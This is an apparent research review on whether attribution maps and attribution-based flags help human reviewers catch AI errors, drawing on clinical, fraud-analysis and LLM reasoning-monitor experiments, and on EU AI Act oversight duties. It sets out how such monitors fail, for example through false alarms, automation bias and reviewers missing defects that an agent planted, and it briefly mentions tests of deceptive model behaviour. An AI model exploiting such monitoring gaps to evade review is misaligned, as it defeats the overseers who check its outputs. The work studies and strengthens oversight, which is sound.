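Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious maps and stop relying on the model. To do so, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that the highlighting reflected what the model had used, and conclude that a model using bones could not be detecting pneumonia. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may never have considered that the model was using the bones.

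The clinicians had little reason to look for an error by the model, because pneumonia is a believable diagnosis for an 80-year-old in respiratory failure. They also found these cases difficult even without AI. An implausible diagnosis would have been easier to catch.

Clinicians may also have assumed that the map was merely imprecise, which would often be sensible, as one experiment shows. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 UK radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders with help from an AI. The radiographers' majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of 30 sets. But when a radiographer had seen an abnormality in an image, the Grad-CAM map matched all the areas they had identified only 22.2% of the time, and 45.8% of the time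 it highlighted none of them.

An attribution map that looks wrong for a correct prediction is a false alarm. Suppose a model is right on 87 of 100 cases, and its map looks wrong for all 13 errors and for 40% of the correct predictions. About 48 maps will look wrong, but only 13 of those (27%) will belong to errors. A reviewer who has learned this from experience will tend to disregard the maps, including the few that reveal a real fault.

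Healthcare Dive also reports that the researchers suggest clinicians may need more practice with explanations and that text might work better than images, but the experiment tested neither idea. It was an online survey of clinicians who make treatment decisions and were younger than average. Other specialists might understand the heat maps better.

### Do experienced readers resist bad advice?

In 216 responses, the 12 reporting radiographers said only twice that the AI would change their diagnosis, and 35 times that it might. Keeping their diagnoses would protect them from a faulty model's errors, but it would also prevent a good model from correcting their own. The experiment cannot show which happened more often, because Rainey and colleagues had no independent diagnoses and treated the radiographers' majority opinion as correct. The radiographers agreed only modestly on the six sets that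 everyone examined.

Clinicians' trust in the AI correlated more strongly with whether they agreed with its heat map (an absolute rank correlation of 0.58) than with whether they agreed with its diagnosis (0.37). A plausible heat map that misrepresents how the model reached its diagnosis could therefore mislead them.

A second experiment did have independent diagnoses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with an AI. It had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 sets of X-rays in the study. Participants judged each image first on its own, then with a Grad-CAM map. Finally, they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence for the whole set. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments at each stage.

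| Cases | Participants | No AI | After heat map | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Students | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| AI wrong | Qualified | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| AI right | Students | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| AI right | Qualified | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Abnormality present | Students | 63.3 | 50.7 | 59.9 |
| Abnormality present | Qualified | 68.4 | 64.5 | 84.8 |

The first two rows matter most for oversight. Neither group resisted the AI's errors better after seeing the heat maps, and both may have done slightly worse, although the change on these cases was not statistically significant. On X-rays with an abnormality, accuracy averaged over the two groups fell significantly, from 65.9% before the heat maps to 57.6% afterwards. The maps therefore seem to have led some people to dismiss abnormalities they had already found.

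The rise after the AI's diagnosis is harder to interpret. Participants judged single images in the first two stages, but in the last they looked again at every image in a set and then judged the set as a whole. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the images again.

Students said the heat map had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. Experience may reduce a bad map's influence, but it did not make the map a useful warning. Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups. That was reasonable for such a poor model, but reviewers can't use a general loss of trust to identify which predictions are wrong.

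The conditions were very different from those in a hospital. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone, only 3% used a diagnostic workstation, and nearly a quarter were first-year students. Before seeing any AI output, participants were right only 52% of the time.

### Geneticists and a misleading clue

In the 2025 preprint *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues tested specialists on a task closer to their usual work. They asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose 18 children from photographs of their faces. Each child had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists first answered alone, then saw the AI's probabilities and answered again. Thirteen also saw a DeepLIFT heat map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

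The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them. When it was right, reviewers' accuracy rose by 19 percentage points with probabilities alone and by 15 points with probabilities and explanations. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21 points in both groups. Adding explanations did not reduce this drop, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

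One photograph showed a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave an 89.5% probability to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heat map highlighted a genuine clue, the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome. A specialist on the research team thought that many clinicians might not know this and that the highlighting might have distracted them or made them doubt the correct diagnosis. Accuracy on this photograph fell in both groups, and fell more in the group with explanations.

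The explanations may have had a more useful effect on confidence. On a scale from −2 to 2, geneticists who saw them became less confident after a wrong prediction (by 0.15, compared with 0.06 without explanations) and more confident after a right one (by 0.41, compared with 0.30). The uncertainty around these averages was large, so this is only weak evidence. The experiment forced participants to choose a diagnosis, but Sümer and colleagues point out that an unconvinced geneticist would normally ask for more information. A small loss of confidence could then lead to a genetic test that catches the error.

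### Accuracy and preference

In other clinical experiments, most of the measured benefit also came from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad map was added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could explain part of it because the neurosurgeons saw the map last.

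*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a similar pattern for skin cancer. The AI's predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly change their accuracy further. The increase in trust was therefore not evidence that explanations made diagnoses more accurate.

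The choice of comparison can also make explanations look more useful than they are. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants who received AI advice with supporting information detected 60% to 62% of infections, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. But participants who saw each feature's contribution did about as well as those who saw similar cases or figures on the AI's general performance. The gain therefore shows that the AI's advice was better than the rule, but it doesn't show that explanations improved the advice.

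In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons an AI's outlines of important structures on an image from a pituitary operation. The surgeons then rated their preferences for five ways of supplementing the outlines.

| Display | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 |
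| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons ranked the saliency map fourth of the five displays and did not significantly prefer it to the plain outlines. One objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Another complained that it focused on the obvious parts and wanted it to highlight the borders between structures, where a mistake is most dangerous.

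That last complaint cannot be about a real attribution, because Khan and colleagues drew the saliency map in an image editor. All the displays were mock-ups with invented but plausible values. The ratings therefore show only what surgeons think they would find useful. Nobody measured whether any display helped them recognise anatomy or notice an error.

The geneticists' opinions of the AI's output were a poor guide to whether it helped them, as was also true of lay readers of highlighted text. They generally liked seeing the AI's probabilities, but these ratings had almost no correlation with whether their answers improved. They rated the heat maps as unhelpful on average, and over a third gave the lowest possible score, but those ratings had a weak positive correlation with improvement (0.15).

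### Fraud analysts and the choice of comparison

Fraud review is closer than diagnosis to the problem of flagging abnormal model behaviour. A model scores payments or orders, and those with high scores trigger alerts. An analyst works out which alerts are false and approves or declines each payment or order.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP values help people judge if a classifier's alerts are correct. The 159 participants, who had basic knowledge of explainable machine learning, judged alerts sometimes with SHAP values and sometimes without. Their comments showed that the SHAP values affected their reasoning, but they still relied mainly on the model's confidence score. The researchers found no significant difference in performance with and without SHAP values.

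Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, moved to a real setting, with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. They added information in three stages:

1. The analyst saw only the transaction data.
2. The analyst saw the data and the model's score.
3. The analyst saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which computes contributions in decision trees.

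Analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, with the data alone. Their accuracy fell when they also saw the score, and each kind of explanation recovered part of the loss. The score and explanation together therefore made analysts faster but less accurate than they were with the data alone. The right comparison depends on what analysts would otherwise see. If they will see the score anyway, an explanation that recovers some of the lost accuracy is worth having.

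The analysts liked LIME least. The researchers thought this was probably because its explanations varied so little from case to case. Such similar explanations cannot help an analyst tell false alerts from real ones.

Even the benefit over the score alone did not appear in a more realistic test. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the same fraud task but removed several simplifications, so that the data and the measure of success matched the business more closely. It found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added value.

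Whether an explanation helps can depend on how success is measured. Suppose an analyst reviews one fraudulent order for £1,000 and nine honest orders for £50 each. If the analyst approves everything, nine of the ten decisions are right, but the company loses £1,000. If the analyst stops the fraud but wrongly declines three honest orders, only seven decisions are right, but the company loses at most £150 in sales. An explanation that led this second analyst to approve everything would raise accuracy but cost the company at least £850.

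### What differs between these settings?

*Independent evidence* gives a reviewer a way to check the model's answer, and the fraud analysts did best when they had only that evidence. But wrong predictions still led Jabbour's participants away from correct answers, although they had symptoms and laboratory results. The same happened to the geneticists, who had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The reporting radiographers kept to their own readings, perhaps because they read X-rays every day. Independent evidence seems to protect reviewers mainly when they are confident in their own interpretation of it.

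If a bank has more alerts than its analysts have time to read, a small loss of accuracy per alert may be acceptable if it lets them review more alerts. We can't tell from the clinical surveys whether this trade-off would make sense in a hospital, because participants answered a few selected cases outside a working shift. A clinician with patients waiting may look at a heat map for only a second or two.

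Training in medicine or fraud does not necessarily teach reviewers how models fail. A doctor may know where pneumonia appears but not that a model might predict it from age. Brief instructions may not be enough to teach this. The geneticists who saw heat maps had received a tutorial on them, but two still reported not knowing how to use them. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had practised on known model faults with reviewers who had not, so it is unclear how much such practice would help.

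Explanations are most promising when a reviewer can check them against the case itself. The AI was right about a photograph of a child with Noonan syndrome, and its heat map emphasised the eyes. The specialist on the research team said that this drew attention to their downward slant, a classic sign of the condition. A geneticist could confirm the sign in the photograph, and the group with heat maps improved more on this image than the group without them. This is a single, selected example, but it fits the earlier finding that people use explanations more when checking is easy.

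However, this kind of check works better for confirming a right answer than for catching a wrong one. The geneticists had a sign to look for when the eyes were highlighted, but Jabbour's clinicians had nothing to confirm in the patient when the collarbones were highlighted, because the problem was in the model. Someone who saw bones highlighted in one elderly patient after another would be more likely to recognise the fault. Jabbour recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour before a model reaches clinicians.

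## How should an attribution-based flag be tested and used?

Reviewers have limited time, so a team should estimate how many flags a method will raise before asking anyone to act on them. That number can be large. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) uses attribution graphs to look for wrong reasoning steps. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on a Boolean logic task, 0.2% of the steps were wrong, and catching 95% of those resulted in a false alarm rate of 79.17%.

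In 10,000 steps there would be 20 errors. The flag would catch 19 and raise about 7,900 false alarms, so about 0.24% of the flagged steps would be wrong. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each flagged step would need 66 hours to find the 19 errors. Reading all 10,000 steps at the same pace would take 83 hours and could find all 20.

### Base rates and thresholds

If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

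share of flags that are correct = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

A flag multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by H/F, which is only 1.2 here. At that ratio, 1.2% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 1%, and 12% at a base rate of 10%. In a test set where half of the steps were wrong, 55% of flags would be correct, which could make a nearly useless flag look reasonable. At the real base rate of 0.2%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.19% for half of the flags to be correct.

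A stricter threshold reduces the workload but misses more errors. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 steps. The first row uses measured rates. The other rows are rough estimates from CRV's AUROC, assuming that its scores follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| Hit rate | Boolean: errors caught | Boolean: false alarms | Boolean: flags correct | Arithmetic: errors caught | Arithmetic: false alarms | Arithmetic: flags correct |
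|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 7,900 | 0.24% | 114 | 3,700 | 3% |
| 50% | 10 | 1,600 | 0.6% | 60 | 210 | 22% |
| 20% | 4 | 330 | 1.2% | 24 | 20 | 55% |

The flag might be usable on arithmetic if a team can accept missing half of the errors, but no threshold in the table makes it usable on Boolean logic.

The best detector also depends on how many flags people can review. Zhao and colleagues tried several classifiers on the same graph summaries. On Boolean logic, a random forest had a lower AUROC than their main classifier (0.617 compared with 0.759) but a higher average precision (4.5% compared with 1.0%). Average precision is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all hit rates. The random forest would suit a team that can check only a few flags, but it had to flag every step to catch 95% of the errors.

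The base rate of errors in a test can differ from the rate in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues kept only the Boolean steps on which two labelling methods agreed, and they note that this removed ambiguous errors more often than clear ones. A monitor in ordinary use would have to handle the ambiguous errors too. The base rate would also be much higher for a team that flagged whole answers instead of steps, since the model's final answers were wrong on 2% to 22% of the Boolean problems, depending on difficulty.

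A model's accuracy is not enough to predict the review workload either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### Planting faults

Natural errors are often too rare for a team to measure a flag's hit rate precisely. If a flag catches 19 of 20 errors, its true hit rate could plausibly be from 75% to nearly 100%. If the team plants 200 faults and the flag catches 190, the range narrows to about 91% to 98%. The team can then use the formula above to calculate the share of flags that would be correct at the real base rate.

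*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for testing an AI's scientific judgment. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy of the work, and introduces one known change. The tester then compares how the AI responds to neutral instructions and to an explicit request to audit the work, and recalculates quantities from the original inputs to find where the AI's answer goes wrong. A team could adapt these steps to test the people who review flagged cases. Changing one thing at a time would show which fault the reviewers noticed or missed.

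Comparing the two kinds of instructions matters because a warning can account for much of reviewers' success in spotting a fault. In the 2022 experiment on planted image shortcuts, people rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and a tool that tested a named concept. A flag that helps only reviewers who already expect a fault would be of little use on an ordinary shift.

Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Bastings and colleagues of whether an attribution method can reveal faults in the model itself. The developer adds known shortcut words to the training text, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. The test's weakness is that the planted fault has to resemble the one the developer is worried about.

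The test should therefore include faults that the flag's designers did not foresee. A separate group can choose some of them in secret, and the team can add real errors from the past. It can also keep whole types of fault out of the data used to build the flag, because a flag may do much worse on types it was not built on. In CRV, a classifier trained on GSM8K word problems had an AUROC of 0.551 on arithmetic, compared with 0.925 for one trained on arithmetic. At a 95% hit rate, the classifier trained on word problems had a false alarm rate of 92%, compared with 37% for the other. Even a varied set of planted faults cannot represent every future failure, so the measured hit rate will probably be higher than the rate in use.

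### Comparing the flag with cheaper signals

An attribution-based flag is worth using only if it finds errors that a method needing less computation would miss with the same amount of review. The table shows how many correct steps a reviewer would have to read per 10,000 steps to catch 95% of the errors. It includes random sampling, the model's confidence (the probability of its top token) and the best of the ten other methods that Zhao and colleagues tested.

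| Task | Random sampling | Model's confidence | Best other method | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 9,500 | 9,500 | 8,800 | 7,900 |
| Arithmetic | 9,400 | 8,400 | 6,300 | 3,700 |
| GSM8K | 8,900 | 8,600 | 8,100 | 7,400 |

CRV was better on every task, and the saving on arithmetic was large. But on GSM8K it saved about 600 readings compared with the next best method, an energy score that uses only the model's output logits. That smaller saving may not justify the extra computation of building an attribution graph for every step.

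Confidence can be more useful on other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that included factual claims, unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive model behaviour. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong outputs with an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. A developer should try asking the model how confident it is before building anything more complicated.

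But the same experiments show the limits of confidence as a signal. On 12.7% of the items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so perfect selection between the two would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The experiments covered 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals and settings for choosing between the human and the AI answer. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. A better signal could therefore raise accuracy considerably, although nobody has shown that attributions would provide one on these tasks.

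Showing reviewers similar training examples is another baseline that takes little work to test against attribution. In the experiment on image labels, these examples helped people at least as much as heat maps did when the images showed everyday objects, but they made people miss more errors when the images showed dog breeds. A developer should therefore judge them, like any other signal, by the errors people catch.

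Random sampling is the minimum standard that a flag has to beat. On the Boolean task, reading 7,920 random steps would find about 16 errors, compared with 19 for CRV. Random sampling can also reveal errors the flag misses, which a team that reviews only flagged cases would never see. But a small sample is not enough when errors are very rare. The 2,080 unflagged Boolean steps contain one error, and a random sample of 100 of them would include it only about 5% of the time.

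### Measuring what reviewers catch

Reviewers may still accept an error that the program has flagged, so the program's hit rate is an upper limit on the share of errors caught through flagging. The test should record separately how many bad outputs and how many good outputs reviewers reject, because overall accuracy can hide a serious loss.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people, some of whom had help from an AI. In one version of this help, people saw three candidate answers with reasons. In the other, the AI divided the task into parts and suggested answers for the parts it was confident about. Each accuracy figure is for the most common answer among three people.

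| Help from the AI | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Suggested answers to parts of the task | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

People using the second kind of help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, even though the help looks successful on overall accuracy alone. The comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. Neither kind of help used feature attributions, but a team testing attributions could miss the same problem if it reported only overall accuracy.

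A test of the flag should count reviewers' errors rather than rely on their opinions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed the defect when a test visibly failed, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed it and still felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

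Some organisations use a language model as the reviewer, which can make the opposite mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models on compliance tasks. Detailed records of how the work had been done made some of these reviewers reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. Results from AI reviewers may not hold for people.

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Sarpong and Commey say that tests with experts doing their real work are often the most useful for decisions, but are also expensive and statistically weak. A team could first run a large test with planted faults, then a smaller trial in everyday work. In settings such as hospitals, the planted faults must not affect anyone's treatment.

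### Repeating the test after changes

A new version of the model can change both its attributions and its error rate. If a better model halved the share of wrong Boolean steps to 0.1% and the flag worked exactly as before, the share of flags that are correct would also halve, to 0.12%, and reviewers would have even less reason to take each flag seriously.

Changing the monitor can matter as much. Zhao and colleagues further trained their transcoders, the substitute layers used to build the graphs, on chat data without changing the original language model. At a 95% hit rate, the false alarm rate fell from 79% to 67% on Boolean logic but rose from 80% to 83% on GSM8K. The team should therefore rerun the old test after any such change, and add some new faults so that it does not gradually tune the flag to a familiar set.

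### What to disclose about the method

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report whenever someone uses attributions as evidence. The right-hand column applies it to flags.

| What to report | Why it matters for a flag |
|---|---|
| The model, its training and the output explained | Probabilities and raw scores can give different flags |
| The features, their grouping and how the display alters the scores | Scores for pixels and regions are not comparable |
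| The baseline | It determines which scores look unusual |
| How the method represents a missing feature | It can give credit to a feature the model does not use |
| The path or sampling plan | It affects the division of credit and the sampling error |
| Which mathematical properties hold | A reviewer may wrongly assume that the scores add up to the output |
| The number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty | Sampling noise causes false alarms and misses |
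| The result of a randomisation test | The scores may barely depend on the model |
| A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | A repeatable score can still be wrong |
| Known failures that apply in this setting | Reviewers need to know when to distrust the scores |

The disclosures can be short. In an example for a credit-risk model with 14 features, Sarpong and Commey report that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the SHAP values understate their joint effect. A loan officer who knows this will not take low SHAP values for both as proof that they hardly mattered.

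The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it covers attributions rather than flags. A team should also disclose the flag's threshold, the base rate, the hit and false alarm rates, the faults it planted, and how reviewers performed.

### Presenting a flag to a reviewer

A flag should prompt the reviewer to look for evidence that does not come from the model. For a loan application, the flag might read: "The attributions for this case are unusual. About 1 in 13 flags like this has pointed to a real error. The method often misses errors in the income data. Check the payslips before deciding." This wording gives the reviewer a specific check to make without implying that the model is probably wrong.

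The programming experiment offers some support for such prompts, because people investigated when they saw a failure. But a failed test is much stronger evidence than an unusual attribution. If nearly every flag is a false alarm, reviewers may learn to ignore them. Telling reviewers about the low success rate is honest and could keep them from relying too much on the flag, but it could also encourage them to dismiss it. A team should also test the flag's wording.

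It is less clear whether the reviewer should also see the attribution. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Focusing on the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify overreliance. A redesigned interface reduced the time people spent finding errors. Heat maps carry a similar risk of overreliance, although an agent's steps are not attributions, as with the radiographers who dismissed abnormalities they had already found. The test should therefore include one group that sees only the flag and another that also sees the attribution.

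#### Before or after the reviewer forms a view?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. This is a reason to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the model's output, the flag or any attribution. The team can then also track how often the AI changed a correct judgment into a wrong one.

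Having reviewers judge a case before they see the flag only partly protects them from being misled by it. The geneticists in the facial photograph experiment answered alone first, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Asking for two judgments also takes longer, and there may not be time for both with thousands of cases a day. A sensible compromise is to require an independent first judgment when a mistake would do serious harm, and to show the flag immediately in other cases.

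Other attempts to reduce the AI's influence have had limited success. Shi and colleagues showed the three candidate answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence in them. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list still chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deceptive behaviour and 16% on a test about values.

#### Keeping reviewers attentive

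Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and maintaining their skill at the underlying task. With the Boolean flag, a reviewer would read about 400 flagged steps for every real error, so fatigue would be hard to avoid.

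Asking people to check everything is not a good alternative. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, which a good flag could help them do. They also wanted clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful role, and contact with other reviewers.

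*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors overseeing an AI, treats badly designed work as a cause of failed oversight as well as a burden on staff. Mixing some random unflagged cases into the queue, without labelling them, can make the work less predictable. This adds to the workload, but reviewers can no longer assume that every case is suspicious, or that every suspicion is a false alarm. The unflagged cases also let the team estimate what the flag misses.

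### What does the law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. In the official text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives as amended in July 2026, three of the duties bear directly on flags. The system's provider must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
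- remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

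Article 14 does not require feature attributions or any other particular method. A provider could offer them as one of the "interpretation tools", but the article sets no minimum hit rate or faithfulness score. Technical standards and industry rules may require more, so a bank or hospital has to check those separately.

These duties do not apply yet. On 24 July 2026 the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes as amending the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products.

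A duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias may be difficult to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act places this duty mainly on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider could warn reviewers about overreliance and still supply a heat map that increases it. A record of how many planted errors reviewers caught, with and without the map, would be much better evidence that they can oversee the system.
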